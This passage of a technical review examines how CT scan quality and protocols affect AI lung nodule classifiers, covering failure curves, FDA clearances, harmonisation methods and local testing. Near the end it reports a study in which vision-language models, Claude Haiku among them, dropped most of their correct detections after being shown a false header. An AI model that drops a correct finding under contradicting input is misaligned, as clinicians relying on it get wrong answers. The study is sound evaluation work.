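|---|---|---|
| All at 0.6 | 0.6 | 21% |
| Half at 0.4, half at 0.8 | 0.6 | 26% |
| All at 0.4 | 0.4 | 39% |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.6 | 0.4 | 34% |

The first two hospitals have the same mean quality, but the classifier makes more errors at the second. Its poor scans have a failure rate of 39% and its good ones 12%. The good scans can't offset the poor ones because their failure rate is already close to the minimum. In the last two rows the effect reverses. Scans at 0.2 already have close to the maximum failure rate, so they fail only slightly more often than scans at 0.4, and including some better scans lowers the overall error rate. If the curve were linear, the spread of quality would not affect the overall error rate.

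A hospital therefore needs to know how its scores are distributed, especially at the low end. If the second hospital raised the scores of its poor scans from 0.4 to 0.6, its failure rate would fall from 26% to 16%. Raising the scores of its good scans from 0.8 to 1.0 would lower the rate only to 25%.

Such differences in error rate are hard to confirm by counting misclassified nodules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 21% and 26%, researchers would need about 1,200 nodules with a known diagnosis from each hospital.

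### Building a quality score

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to assess an image: testing how well people or software perform a task with it, asking readers for an overall rating, or calculating a number from the pixels. The authors, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warn that the three often disagree. A failure curve already has task performance on its vertical axis, so the score on its horizontal axis has to come from a different type of assessment.

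The easiest score to calculate uses the recorded settings, for example by entering them in the noise formula. But a score based only on these settings would be the same for a slim patient and a large patient scanned with the same settings, although the large patient's images would be noisier.

A score computed from pixels can account for the patient's size without a separate measurement. A simple version combines the noise in a uniform patch with the sharpness of edges. *RIQE* (Mattiussi, 2026) uses 36 statistics of local brightness and texture. Its score is the distance between an image's statistics and those of 3,792 full-dose CT slices from 158 patients, so a lower score is better. In all 240 pairs of chest images from ten other patients, the version with a simulated 10% dose scored worse than the full-dose version.

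The choice of reference images strongly affects the score. Mattiussi also fitted the method to ordinary photographs, using settings published for photographic quality. That version rated all 240 reduced-dose abdominal images as better than their full-dose counterparts.

Readers' image quality ratings, usually from 1 to 5, are easy to understand but may not match the software's performance, or even the readers' own. In Christe and colleagues' experiment, the median rating fell from 5 to 2.75 between the highest and lowest doses. The radiologists' sensitivity fell only from 92% to 83%, while the detector's sensitivity for ground-glass nodules fell from 59% to 21%. A fitted curve of sensitivity against rating would therefore be much steeper for the software than for the radiologists who gave the ratings.

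The scale of the score also changes the shape of the curve. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of dose, so errors that rise in a straight line with noise will curve steeply when plotted against dose. A reader should check what is on the horizontal axis before interpreting a plateau or a sudden drop.

### Fitting and checking a curve

The software classifies each nodule either correctly or incorrectly. If the curve predicts a failure rate e at that nodule's quality score, the probability of the observed result is e if the software was wrong and 1 − e if it was right. Multiplying these probabilities over all nodules gives the binomial likelihood, and a computer searches for the floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope that maximize it. Suppose the software gets 5 of 20 nodules wrong at q = 0.6. The invented curve predicts a 21% failure rate there, and this result is 2.4 times as likely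 under that curve as under one that predicts 40%. The method automatically gives more weight to quality levels with more nodules.

*Liver Lesion Detection with Task-Specific Organ-Level Tube Current Modulation* (2026) fitted binomial logistic curves of human readers' sensitivity against lesion size in 22 patients. It used each curve to calculate the sizes at which readers found 50% and 90% of lesions, with confidence intervals. A nodule study could use the same method to report the image quality score at which a classifier misses 10% of cancers.

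Researchers can account for repeated results from the same patient by including a patient term in the model, as in a mixed-effects model, or by using a bootstrap. In a bootstrap, they draw patients at random with replacement, keep all of each patient's images together, refit the curve, and repeat this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

Mattiussi used this method and points out that it can understate uncertainty. All ten chest patients had perfect results, so every bootstrap sample did too, and the interval ran from 100% to 100%. An exact binomial calculation for ten successes out of ten patients gives 69% to 100%, which better reflects the uncertainty in such a small sample.

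The data must also cover enough of the curve. Hospitals usually repeat or discard very poor scans, so an archive might contain only scores from 0.6 to 0.9. Over that range, this exponential curve stays within about 0.2 percentage points of the invented logistic one:

error = 0.10 + 0.108 × 0.43^((q − 0.6) ÷ 0.1)

The exponential and logistic curves are too similar to distinguish with any realistic dataset over the range of image quality used to fit them. At a quality score of q = 0.4, however, the exponential predicts an error rate of 68% and the logistic 39%, and at q = 0.3 the exponential predicts more than 100%. A hospital should not use a fitted curve for images of lower quality than those used to fit it.

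The strongest check is to leave out each hospital in turn, fit the curve to the others, and compare its predictions with the errors at the hospital left out. If that hospital's failure rate is higher than predicted at every quality score, its nodules may simply be harder to classify. If the predictions are wrong only for poor scans, the score may not measure everything that is wrong with those images. A curve that predicts no better than the average failure rate of the other hospitals has no practical value.

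### Graded results for nodule software

Among nodule classifiers, the malignancy classifier that researchers tested in Bern comes closest to having a curve that relates error to an image quality score. Its miss rates under the rule-in threshold at full, 25% and 5% dose lie within 0.2 percentage points of a straight line when plotted against the noise that the square-root rule predicts. But three points are too few to distinguish a line from the start of an S-curve, and there is no matching curve for false alarms because the study included no benign nodules.

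*Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* also reports results at three levels, this time for a detector. The miss rate rose in nearly equal steps of 14 and 17 percentage points as the reconstruction interval grew relative to the nodule's diameter, but the groups differ in nodule size as well as image quality.

Tsuchiya and colleagues plotted their detector's results at six doses. They describe the rise in detection with filtered back projection as exponential but give no equation or fit. Detection rose by 62, 12, 5, 4 and 2 percentage points with each successive increase in dose. Exponential growth would produce growing gains, so a curve that levels off describes these results better.

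The steep part of that curve falls between the two lowest doses, 0.1 and 0.3 mGy, so the midpoint could be almost anywhere in that range and the slope could be gentle or nearly vertical. More scans at higher doses would not narrow down either one. According to *Learning to Observe*, perception researchers often choose each new stimulus close to the current estimate of the threshold. Researchers with a phantom could choose doses the same way.

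### Observed curves for aneurysms and body measurements

Two studies of other CT software took measurements at more doses. Neither tested a nodule classifier, but their results indicate what shapes a fitted curve might need to have.

Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, scanned a head phantom with three aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. They scanned it three times at each of 21 doses from 0.47 to 20.09 mGy and reconstructed every scan with both an iterative method and filtered back projection. They then ran a commercial detector from Aidoc on the images.

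Each aneurysm gave a differently shaped curve, so a single curve for all three would average out these differences. With iterative reconstruction, the detector missed a 4 mm aneurysm of the middle cerebral artery in all three scans at the lowest dose and found it in every scan at the other 20 doses. It always found the 4 mm aneurysm near the base of the skull at 5 and 6 mGy and at 8 mGy and above, but in only 7 of the 15 scans taken at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 mGy. It found the smallest aneurysm, 2 mm across, in only three scans, one each at 1, 2 and 5 mGy.

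With filtered back projection, the detector sometimes missed the aneurysm near the skull base even at 15 and 19 mGy, although it found it consistently at doses in between. None of the three standard forms can represent this, because in each of them error can only fall as quality rises. These misses might be due to chance, as there were only three scans per dose. Goelz and colleagues suggest that the detector was trained on few high-dose images or images made with filtered back projection. If so, its errors depend partly on how unfamiliar an image is, even when the image quality is high.

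Five neuroradiologists rated all three aneurysms as visible in every scan above 2 mGy. Their task was easier than the detector's because they only had to say whether each known aneurysm was visible. Their quality ratings did not differ between the two reconstruction methods, but the detector found the aneurysm near the skull base 52 times with iterative reconstruction and 42 times with filtered back projection. A score based on those ratings could not have predicted this difference. The detector's US clearance covers only aneurysms above 5 mm, so its results on larger ones might be more consistent.

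In *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) used 50 chest scans to test software that looks for conditions other than lung nodules, such as fatty liver and weak bones. They simulated doses from 1% to 75% of the original, which averaged 6.4 mGy. The table gives the share of patients whom the software classified the same way as at full dose.

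| Condition | Result at reduced dose | Main cause of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 94% at 3% dose | – |
| Fatty liver | 88% at 3% dose | shift in measured density |
| Weak bones | 98% at 25% dose, then a sharp fall | failure to outline the vertebra |
| Calcium in the heart's arteries | 96% at 25% dose, no output below 5% | failure to produce a result |
| Emphysema | 58% at 25% dose | shift in measured density |

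Emphysema software measures how much of the lung is below −950 HU. Noise pushes the values of healthy lung in both directions, so more of them fall below the cut-off and the software reports disease that isn't there. When Li and colleagues corrected for the average shift in density at each dose, accuracy at 25% dose rose from 58% to 92%. The images were the same, so the position of a failure curve depends on the software's calibration as well as on image quality. A similar correction might help nodule software that uses fixed density cut-offs, but it would need testing.

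Li and colleagues used the full-dose results as the reference standard, so the error at full dose is zero by definition and the true minimum error is unknown. They also simulated each patient's doses by scaling a single noise pattern up or down, which probably makes the results change more smoothly from dose to dose than they would with separate scans.

### One score or several

Soliman recommends at least two image quality scores, one for detection and one for measurement, because noise and the kernel caused different problems. Soliman argues that no single score can describe the scans on which a detector is reliable.

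Standard scores also weigh noise and blur differently. *CT-DegradBench* (2026) damaged CT images by known amounts and correlated the severity of the damage with several common scores, where −1 would be a perfect match. For the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is based on the average squared difference from the undamaged image, the correlation was −0.66 for noise but only −0.28 for blur. Visual information fidelity, another common score, tracked blur more closely (−0.89) than noise (−0.67). Both scores require an undamaged copy of the same image, which a hospital doesn't have for a new patient.

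Christe and colleagues' results raise the same problem with dose. Their detector found 58.9% of ground-glass nodules at 100 mAs and 80 kV but only 35.6% at 50 mAs and 120 kV, although the first setting used 42% less radiation and should have produced noisier images. A score based on dose or noise would have ranked the two settings in the wrong order. The researchers rearranged the nodules for each setting, so differences in position may explain some of the gap.

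The main reply is that a score can still be useful for one product and one family of similar protocols. Tsuchiya and colleagues' measurements allow a rough test of this claim. They calculated a contrast-to-noise ratio from a 12 mm solid nodule, and the next table compares this ratio with the share of eligible nodules that the detector found.

| Dose index | Filtered back projection: ratio | Nodules found | Deep-learning reconstruction: ratio | Nodules found |
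|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mGy | 1.0 | 0% | 25.7 | 75.0% |
| 0.3 mGy | 2.7 | 61.9% | 26.7 | 79.8% |
| 0.6 mGy | 3.7 | 73.8% | 29.4 | 83.3% |
| 1.2 mGy | 5.3 | 78.6% | 32.2 | 82.1% |
| 2.5 mGy | 8.4 | 82.1% | 38.4 | 83.3% |
| 5.1 mGy | 11.8 | 84.5% | 47.0 | 84.5% |

Within each of these two methods, detection rose almost steadily with the ratio. But filtered back projection at a ratio of 11.8 gave better detection than deep-learning reconstruction at 25.7, so the ratio was misleading across methods, and a single curve for both would be wrong.

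A higher ratio does not always mean better detection, even within one reconstruction method. With hybrid iterative reconstruction, the ratio rose from 20.7 at 0.6 mGy to 30.1 at 0.1 mGy, but detection fell from 82.1% to 71.4%. A hospital would have to check that a score tracks detection with its own reconstruction method before relying on it.

Mattiussi's results also favour comparisons between similar images. The correlation between the RIQE score and radiologists' ratings was only −0.24 across 1,000 abdominal images, but −0.47 among degraded versions of the same or neighbouring slices. Image statistics differed more between full-dose chest images from GE and Siemens scanners than between full-dose and reduced-dose images from the same Siemens patients. A hospital's scores could therefore change more if it switched scanner manufacturer than if it cut the dose, regardless of how the software's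 errors changed.

Researchers can test whether a quality score omits information that helps predict classifier errors by adding noise, sharpness and slice thickness to the model that predicts error from the score. If these measures still help predict errors among scans with the same score, the score alone is not enough. A surface relating error to two or three quality measures would then fit better than a curve, but estimating it would require many more nodules.

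### Better-looking images with fewer visible lesions

Delfino and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists looked for liver metastases on standard-dose scans with filtered back projection and on reduced-dose scans with AI reconstruction.

| | Standard dose, filtered back projection | Reduced dose, AI reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in the metastases | 3.5 | 4.2 |
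| Metastases found | 159 of 161 (98.8%) | 136 of 161 (84.5%) |

The AI images had better ratings and signal-to-noise ratios, but the radiologists missed 25 metastases on them, compared with 2 on the other images. A curve that used either measure as its quality score would have predicted fewer misses on the AI images. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so it can't show which caused the extra misses. It also tested people rather than software.

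Mattiussi found a similar problem by inserting faint artificial lesions, 4 mm across, into noisy abdominal images. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but keeps strong edges, improved the RIQE score in all 18 images, even at a strength that left only 29% of the lesion's signal and lowered the detectability index from 0.51 to 0.33. Gaussian smoothing that changed the image by the same amount left 70% of the signal and an index of 0.48, but never improved the score.

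These lesions differed from their surroundings by only 10 HU, far less than a ground-glass nodule differs from lung, so the loss for nodules may be smaller. Mattiussi nevertheless advises against using the score alone to choose or adjust noise-reducing filters. A hospital that tuned its reconstruction for the best score could make the faintest lesions harder to find.

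## Using one tool in hospitals with different protocols

A hospital might have two CT scanners from different manufacturers and, like OHSU, make 3 mm slices for routine chest scans and 1 mm slices for screening. Before buying one nodule classifier for all these scans, it needs to know whether the developer's reported accuracy will hold on its own images. That depends partly on the tool's acquisition envelope, the range of scan settings and image properties it has been tested on.

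### What the clearance summaries state

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each product it clears for sale in the United States. RevealAI-Lung, cleared in January 2026 (FDA, 2026), and Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic, cleared in 2021 (FDA, 2021), both score nodules that a radiologist has clicked on. Virtual Nodule Clinic uses the 10-point score that Peters and colleagues tested at simulated low doses. eyonis LCS, cleared in February 2026 (FDA, 2026), finds nodules itself and then scores them.

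| | RevealAI-Lung | Optellum | eyonis LCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended nodules | found by chance, 6–15 mm | found by chance, 5–30 mm, not nonsolid | found at screening, 4–30 mm, not nonsolid |
| Limit on slices | spacing of 5 mm at most | none stated | in a separate document |
| Limit on kernel | none stated | none stated | in a separate document |
| Limit on dose | none stated | none stated | "low-dose", with details in a separate document |
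| Software's own accuracy by thickness, kernel or dose | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The RevealAI-Lung and Optellum classifiers exclude screening scans, and eyonis LCS covers only low-dose screening scans, so none of the three would suit the hospital's plan. Both classifiers were nevertheless trained mostly on screening data. RevealAI-Lung was trained on nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), and 95% of Optellum's training nodules came from screening.

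RevealAI-Lung's limit applies to the spacing between slices, not their thickness, and it allows scans with contiguous 5 mm slices. In such a scan, a 6 mm solid nodule split evenly between two slices keeps only 60% of its contrast along the line through its center. The FDA summary mentions a test of how dose affects the score but doesn't give the result.

According to the Optellum summary, which Innolitics reproduces on its website, the test scans came from 300 patients, half of them with cancer, and had slice spacings of up to 2.5 mm. Only three scans had a spacing from 1.5 mm to just under 2 mm, the range that includes OHSU's routine protocol. The dose index was available for only 112 patients and ranged from 1.6 to 32.8 mGy.

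Slice spacing was also linked to diagnosis in that test. Of the 152 scans with a spacing under 1.5 mm, 101 showed cancers, compared with 49 of the other 148. A program that ignored the nodule and called every closely spaced scan malignant would have been right for 200 of the 300 patients. The overall AUC of 0.867 can't rule out that Optellum's network used this shortcut, though these counts don't show that it did. Optellum found no significant difference in how much the score helped doctors across slice thicknesses or kernels, but this is weaker evidence than showing that the score itself stays the same.

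The public summary for eyonis LCS refers readers to a DICOM Conformance Statement for the exact image requirements, and a hospital would have to obtain this technical document. US rules for this class of software, which Innolitics reproduces with the summary, require enough test cases to estimate performance in important subsets. The rules list image acquisition as one way to define those subsets, so the maker may have results by scan setting that the summary omits.

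Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI* describes a detector that supports slices thinner than 3 mm, which would exclude the hospital's routine images. Another summary on Innolitics reports that using slices of 3.5 to 5 mm instead of 1 mm had little effect on a function that removes vessels from the image, but the test did not cover malignancy scores.

The hospital should ask each maker for accuracy by slice thickness, kernel and dose, and how many cancers each figure is based on. It should also ask whether the software rejects an unsuitable series or scores it anyway. For a product that reports nodule type, results by kernel matter most, given the Tianjin errors. One such product is qCT Lung, which describes a nodule's texture and calcification. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software for Lung Nodule* (Hall, 2026) reported its clearance in November.

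### A separate series for the software

The simplest fix is often to create a separate series of images for the software. A technologist can set the scanner to compute this series from every routine scan, with thin slices and the kernel that the software's maker used in testing. Radiologists keep the series they prefer, and the patient receives no extra radiation.

Thin slices reconstructed from a routine scan will be noisier than the routine slices, but probably not too noisy for software that works on screening scans. Going from 3 mm to 1 mm slices raises noise by 73% with filtered back projection. But if the routine scan used 100 effective mAs and the screening scan 25, the routine scan's 1 mm images would still have half the noise of the screening images.

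If the software needs its own reconstruction, the hospital has to set it up in advance, because scanners often delete the raw data after reconstruction. The hospital also has to make sure that the right series reaches the software. A rule that sends the thinnest series could pick one with a sharp kernel, which in Tianjin caused most solid nodules to be classified as calcified. The thinnest slices may not be best either, since the detector in Kang and colleagues' phantom study almost stopped working at 0.625 mm.

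A hospital usually can't reconstruct an extra series for scans from other hospitals, because they arrive without raw data. A patient's old scans also keep their original settings, so the first comparison after the switch to the new series may reflect a change in the images as well as a real change in the nodule.

### The radiation cost of less noise

The hospital could also narrow its protocols so that both scanners use the same slice thickness, similar kernels and similar exposure. Matching thickness and kernel doesn't expose patients to more radiation, but raising the tube current does. Because noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, halving the noise takes four times the dose.

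Screening dose limits leave little room to reduce noise by raising the tube current. In the 120 kV screening example, 25 mAs gave a dose index of about 2 mGy. At the same voltage and pitch, the 3 mGy limit would allow about 37 mAs, which would reduce noise by only 18%. The 200 mA that Gil and colleagues recommend would give 100 mAs with a half-second rotation, and a dose index of about 8 mGy.

The dose also adds up over years of screening, and most people screened never develop lung cancer. Someone screened annually from age 50 to 80 would have 31 scans. At 1.6 mSv each, the total is about 50 mSv, and at four times the exposure it is about 200 mSv. Radiation itself carries a small cancer risk, so a hospital would need good evidence that the extra current prevents missed cancers. That evidence is thin for malignancy classifiers, since cutting the dose by three quarters changed the Bern classifier's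 results only slightly.

Radiation limits are looser for routine scans, but the same reasoning applies. A noise-suppressing reconstruction adds no radiation, but the hospital would have to test it with the software because some methods also smooth away faint nodules. The hospital could also limit the extra radiation to fewer people, as Lv and colleagues propose, by giving an extra high-resolution scan only to patients whose nodules score above a cut-off.

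### Resetting the threshold

If a new protocol shifts all the classifier's scores in the same way, the hospital can adjust its threshold instead of changing its scans. For example, if every score halves, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2.5% restores the original decisions. No single threshold can restore them if the protocol raises some scores and lowers others.

A hospital can check whether a new protocol has shifted the software's scores or changed how it ranks patients, without knowing who has cancer. Suppose it computes an old-protocol series and a new-protocol series from each of 200 scans, and the software flags 40 patients on the old series. The hospital then chooses a threshold that flags 40 on the new series. If 38 of them are the same patients, the scores have mostly shifted, and the new threshold works about as well as the old one. If only 25 are the same, the protocol has changed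 the ranking. This method makes results consistent with the old series but doesn't correct any mistakes the software made on it.

The Bern study's rule-in and rule-out results suggest that a hospital may need to reset one threshold but not another. If the hospital's protocols produce different scores, each protocol also needs its own threshold, and staff have to know which one applies to each scan.

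What a score means also depends on how common cancer is among the nodules a hospital sees. For each score, Optellum shows doctors the share of nodules that were malignant, for a population where 30% of all nodules are malignant. In the summary's example, a score of 10 corresponds to 93%. If the software separated cancers from benign nodules equally well where only 5% are malignant, the same score would correspond to about 62%. A hospital that corrected for its scanner but not for its malignancy rate could still misread the score.

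### Training on many protocols

Developers can make a tool less sensitive to scan settings by training it on images from many scanners and doses. Ahmadyar and colleagues took a similar approach to nodule detection, using an ensemble and simulated doses.

In *Impact of CT dose on AI performance*, Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues (2026) scanned a liver phantom on 13 scanners from four manufacturers. They varied the actual dose by changing the exposure in mAs, which gave dose indexes from 1 to 14 mGy. They then compared radiomics with three neural networks by measuring how stable the numbers each method extracted from the images were across doses. They measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 means perfect consistency.

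| Method | Scans used in pretraining | Mean ICC across doses |
|---|---|---|
| Radiomics | none | 0.84 |
| Small neural network | 60 | 0.84 |
| SwinUNETR | 5,050 | 0.95 |
| CT-FM | 148,000 | 0.93 |

The two large networks were clearly more stable. Martín Asiain and colleagues attribute CT-FM's good results to large, varied training data, but the number of scans can't be the whole explanation, because SwinUNETR was trained on far fewer scans and was slightly more stable. The networks also differ in design.

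The gap matters more in practice than it appears to, because this form of ICC measures the reliability of an average across all five doses. For a single scan, an ICC of 0.84 corresponds to about 0.50, and 0.95 to about 0.80. This ICC also does not reflect any shift that affects every image equally, although such a shift could move scores across a threshold.

A network can perform well across doses even if its internal representation of an image still reflects the dose. A simple classifier using CT-FM's representations could identify which of the five doses had produced an image 65% of the time, against 20% by chance, yet CT-FM still distinguished the types of liver tissue well across doses. The phantom contained no lung nodules, so the study supports this approach to training but doesn't show how much it would help a nodule classifier.

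### Resampling and kernel conversion

Resampling gives all scans the same spacing by calculating new values between the existing ones. Many networks need this because they are built for a fixed grid, but it can't restore lost detail. If a 4 mm nodule is split evenly between two 5 mm slices, each slice shows it at 40% of full contrast, and so does a new slice calculated halfway between them, because it is their average. The new slice also has about 29% less noise than its neighbours if their noise is independent, so resampled thick slices don't look like real thin ones.

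Kernel conversion makes an image produced with one kernel resemble an image produced with another. Park, Kang and Jeong, in *Foundation Model-based Unsupervised CT Kernel Conversion*, tested it on paired images from nine patients by measuring the share of the lung that counted as emphysema. Conversion reduced the average difference between sharp-kernel and smooth-kernel results from 11.0 percentage points to 2.3. Emphysema measurement and AVIEW's nodule typing both rely on fixed density cut-offs, so conversion might help with nodule typing too, but the study did not test this. It also checked only whether the two kernels' results agreed, not whether either was correct.

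Converting sharp images to smooth ones should be safer than the reverse, because smoothing removes information, while sharpening has to amplify or invent detail. If a classifier relies on fine spikes at a nodule's edge, invented detail could mislead it, and smoothing could remove real detail it needs.

### Statistical harmonisation

ComBat, short for "combine batches", corrects the numerical features that radiomics classifiers use and leaves the images alone. For each protocol, it estimates how far a feature's average and spread differ from those of the whole dataset, and then removes the difference. In simplified form:

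corrected value = overall mean + (value − protocol mean) × overall spread ÷ protocol spread

The full method also makes the estimates for small groups steadier by combining information from many features.

ComBat can do harm when the mix of patients differs between protocols. Suppose a feature is always 10 for benign nodules and 20 for malignant ones, whatever the scanner. If 80% of nodules under protocol A are malignant and 20% under protocol B, the averages are 18 and 12. With equal numbers of nodules under each protocol, ComBat would move both averages to 15. A malignant nodule would then measure 17 under protocol A and 23 under protocol B. The correction would create a scanner effect where none existed and remove part of the real difference between malignant and benign nodules.

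Huchthausen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Training Set Augmentation and Biology-Aware Harmonization Improve Radiomic Models for Lung Cancer*, faced this problem at one US centre when they tried to predict cancer in nodules that doctors had read as benign or uncertain at the time of the scan. A radiomics classifier trained on such scans alone, with ComBat, had an AUC of only 0.58. They added 225 scans of more advanced nodules, 189 of them malignant, to the training data. They used three methods to correct for tube voltage, scanner manufacturer, contrast agent and the size of the spot in the X-ray tube that emits the beam.

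| Correction of the training data | Features unaffected by the four settings | AUC on early nodules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | – |
| All scans together | 13.2% | no consistent improvement |
| Together, with a term for each group of nodules | 40.5% | 0.74 |
| Each group separately | 93.5% | 0.71 |

Correcting all the scans together made matters slightly worse. Among the advanced benign nodules, none of the features depended on contrast agent before the correction, but 45% did afterwards. Contrast agent tends to build up more in tumours, and doctors had used it more often for suspicious nodules, so a single correction could not work for both benign and malignant nodules.

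The last two rows show that removing the effect of scan settings does not guarantee better predictions. Separate correction removed it from more than twice as many features as the version with a term for each group, but the AUC was no higher. Some of those features may only appear corrected, because there were only 36 scans of advanced benign nodules and the tests could have missed remaining effects. The AUCs come from 50 random splits of data from the same 39 patients, so the published intervals (0.69 to 0.79 for the better method) understate their uncertainty.

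Huchthausen and colleagues did not correct for slice thickness or kernel, the settings that affect radiomic features most in other studies. ComBat also needs scans from each protocol to estimate a correction, so it can't correct the first scan from a new protocol. The hospital in the example could apply ComBat to a commercial product only if the maker gave it access to the product's internal features.

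### How many cancers a local test needs

A local test is the most direct way to find out whether a tool works on the hospital's own scans. The number of malignant nodules it needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. If the true sensitivity is p and the hospital wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, then

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 7 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0049, or 100 malignant nodules. The last column shows how many nodules the hospital would have to follow up if 5% were malignant.

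| Margin | Malignant nodules | All nodules |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | 980 |
| ±7 points | 100 | 2,000 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 3,920 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 10,900 |

A small hospital that confirms 20 suitable cancers a year would need five years to reach 100, and by then it might have a new scanner or a new version of the software. If the software caught 17 of the 20 cancers in the first year, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 62% to 97%, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent tool from a poor one.

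Manufacturers also get less precise estimates when they divide their test cases by scan setting. In the eyonis LCS test, which included 342 patients with cancer, sensitivity was 84.5% (confidence interval 80.2% to 88.2%). If those patients were spread evenly over the nine combinations of three slice thicknesses and three kernels, each combination would have 38 cancers and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This may be one reason why clearance summaries rarely give sensitivity by scan setting.

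Comparing two protocols is harder still if each is used on different patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, the hospital would need about 250 malignant nodules under each protocol. If it instead reconstructed the same scans both ways, about 110 in total would be enough, assuming the classifier detected 12% of them only on the old series and 2% only on the new one.

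The hospital can learn something from even fewer scans by counting changed results instead of errors, because this requires no diagnoses. It could compute both series for 50 patients and count how many scores cross the threshold. If ten do, the new series clearly needs attention. If none do, the true share could still be as high as 7%, but a large effect is unlikely.

Phantoms and degraded scans can fill some of the remaining gaps. Scanning a phantom on both machines can reveal differences in detection or measured size, and staff can repeat the test after every protocol change. A phantom can't test malignancy scores, but the hospital can test them on archived scans of patients with known diagnoses, using a computer to make the slices thicker or the images noisier. Simulated thickness is more trustworthy than simulated noise, so the hospital should treat failures on simulated noise only as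 a warning.

Hospitals with the same scanner model and protocol could also share the work of testing a tool by pooling their cancer cases, provided they report each hospital's results as well as the total. *Standardized platform to evaluate, compare, and analyze AI-based software* (Ouyang, Togka and colleagues) describes an independent test set of 560 scans from a European screening trial, which the organisers withhold from the software companies. The platform can help a hospital choose between products, but it tests them on the trial's protocols, which may differ from the hospital's own.

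Local evidence is scarce. At the same congress, Paramasamy and colleagues presented a review of 98 articles on commercial nodule software from 16 companies. Most of the articles were about detection, and none examined the software's local impact or its effect on patient outcomes.

### Checking incoming images

A tool that passes its first test can still fail later, for example after a scanner upgrade. In May 2026 the ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) approved a practice parameter (a formal professional guideline) for AI in imaging. According to Soliman, it recommends that hospitals test each tool locally before using it, keep a list of tools and versions, monitor real-world performance, and decide in advance when to stop using a tool. Hospitals that adopt these practices can earn a voluntary ACR designation, and Soliman expects formal accreditation to follow in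 2027.

The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that measures how often a tool's results agree with labels taken from radiologists' reports and collects anonymised details about patients and examinations. Comparing results with reports can reveal a problem sooner than waiting for biopsies. But a tool can agree with a report and still be wrong, especially if the radiologist saw the AI result before writing the report.

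Soliman argues that such monitoring can detect a change in performance but can't tell whether the scans or the patients changed. A hospital should therefore also check whether incoming images still fall within the tool's acquisition envelope. For example, if agreement drops the week a scanner's reconstruction software changes, a record of image noise and sharpness would point to the cause.

The hospital may not need a new kind of measurement to detect changes in kernel or slice thickness, since the DICOM header would reveal most of them. Soliman's pixel fingerprint can catch some that the header misses, but its link to classifier errors is unproven.

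| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness, spacing and kernel in the header | the wrong series | wrong or ambiguous labels |
| Position of each slice | gaps in the scan | changes in noise or sharpness |
| Noise and sharpness in the pixels | unannounced changes in dose or reconstruction | changes in the patients |
| Share of nodules given each type or score | sudden changes in results | the cause of the change |
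| Agreement with radiologists' reports | disagreements that need review | cancers that both missed |

Counting the nodules of each type is particularly easy. A hospital that checked these counts weekly would probably notice a surge in nodules labeled calcified, like the one the sharp kernel caused in Tianjin, without needing biopsies.

Missing slices also need a check. The makers of RevealAI-Lung and Optellum both excluded scans with missing slices from their validation data, so their accuracy figures don't cover such scans. A header summary can describe a scan as complete even if slices were lost in transfer. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) tested ways of detecting missing slices on 60 pairs of NLST series, each pair from one examination, after removing slices from some of them. A simple rule that compared the two series' pixels missed 1 of 360 altered views and none of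 48 views from real pairs whose coverage did not match.

Avelar then gave the same task to vision-language models, general AI models that accept both images and text. Some detected nearly all the defects from the image alone. But Claude Haiku 5.5 abandoned 91% of its correct detections when it received a false header summary after answering, compared with 2% when it received the image and the header together. For another model, Nemotron, the figures were 100% and 43%. Adding a sentence that told the models to trust the image if it disagreed with the header cut the reversals to 9% or less.

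A hospital that wants to use such a model to screen scans should therefore test it with false headers, supplied in the same order as its own system would supply them. It should also count the good scans that the model rejects. Haiku rejected 55% of the intact pairs in one version of the test, which would make it useless as a filter even if it caught every defect. The simple rule is the better choice for missing slices.

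### Standard protocols or robust software

Hospitals can adopt standard protocols now, even if a maker is unwilling to retrain its software. Standard protocols also make a local test easier to interpret, because one result then applies to most of the hospital's scans, and they make it easier to compare a nodule with its earlier images.

Full standardisation is probably not achievable. Even in a planned experiment on a single phantom, Martín Asiain and colleagues could not use identical settings on all 13 scanners because of differences between manufacturers. Patients also differ in size, and radiologists need different images for different diseases. Adding a standard series for the software avoids some of these conflicts, but a hospital still can't impose its protocol on scans from elsewhere.

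Robust software would cope with scans made with different protocols, and one improvement by the maker could help every customer. Proving that it works is difficult because stable scores are useful only if accuracy also stays high. A program that gave every nodule the same score would be robust but useless. Training a network to ignore fine texture might make its scores more consistent across reconstruction kernels but also make it worse at recognising small cancers.

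For the hospital in the example, a dedicated thin-slice series is the better starting point, because it adds no radiation and the hospital can test it on a few dozen patients. Robustness to different settings matters most for scans the hospital can't control. Until the software's maker can show that it is accurate on such scans, the software should withhold its score when an outside scan's settings fall beyond the tested range, and the hospital should record how often that happens.
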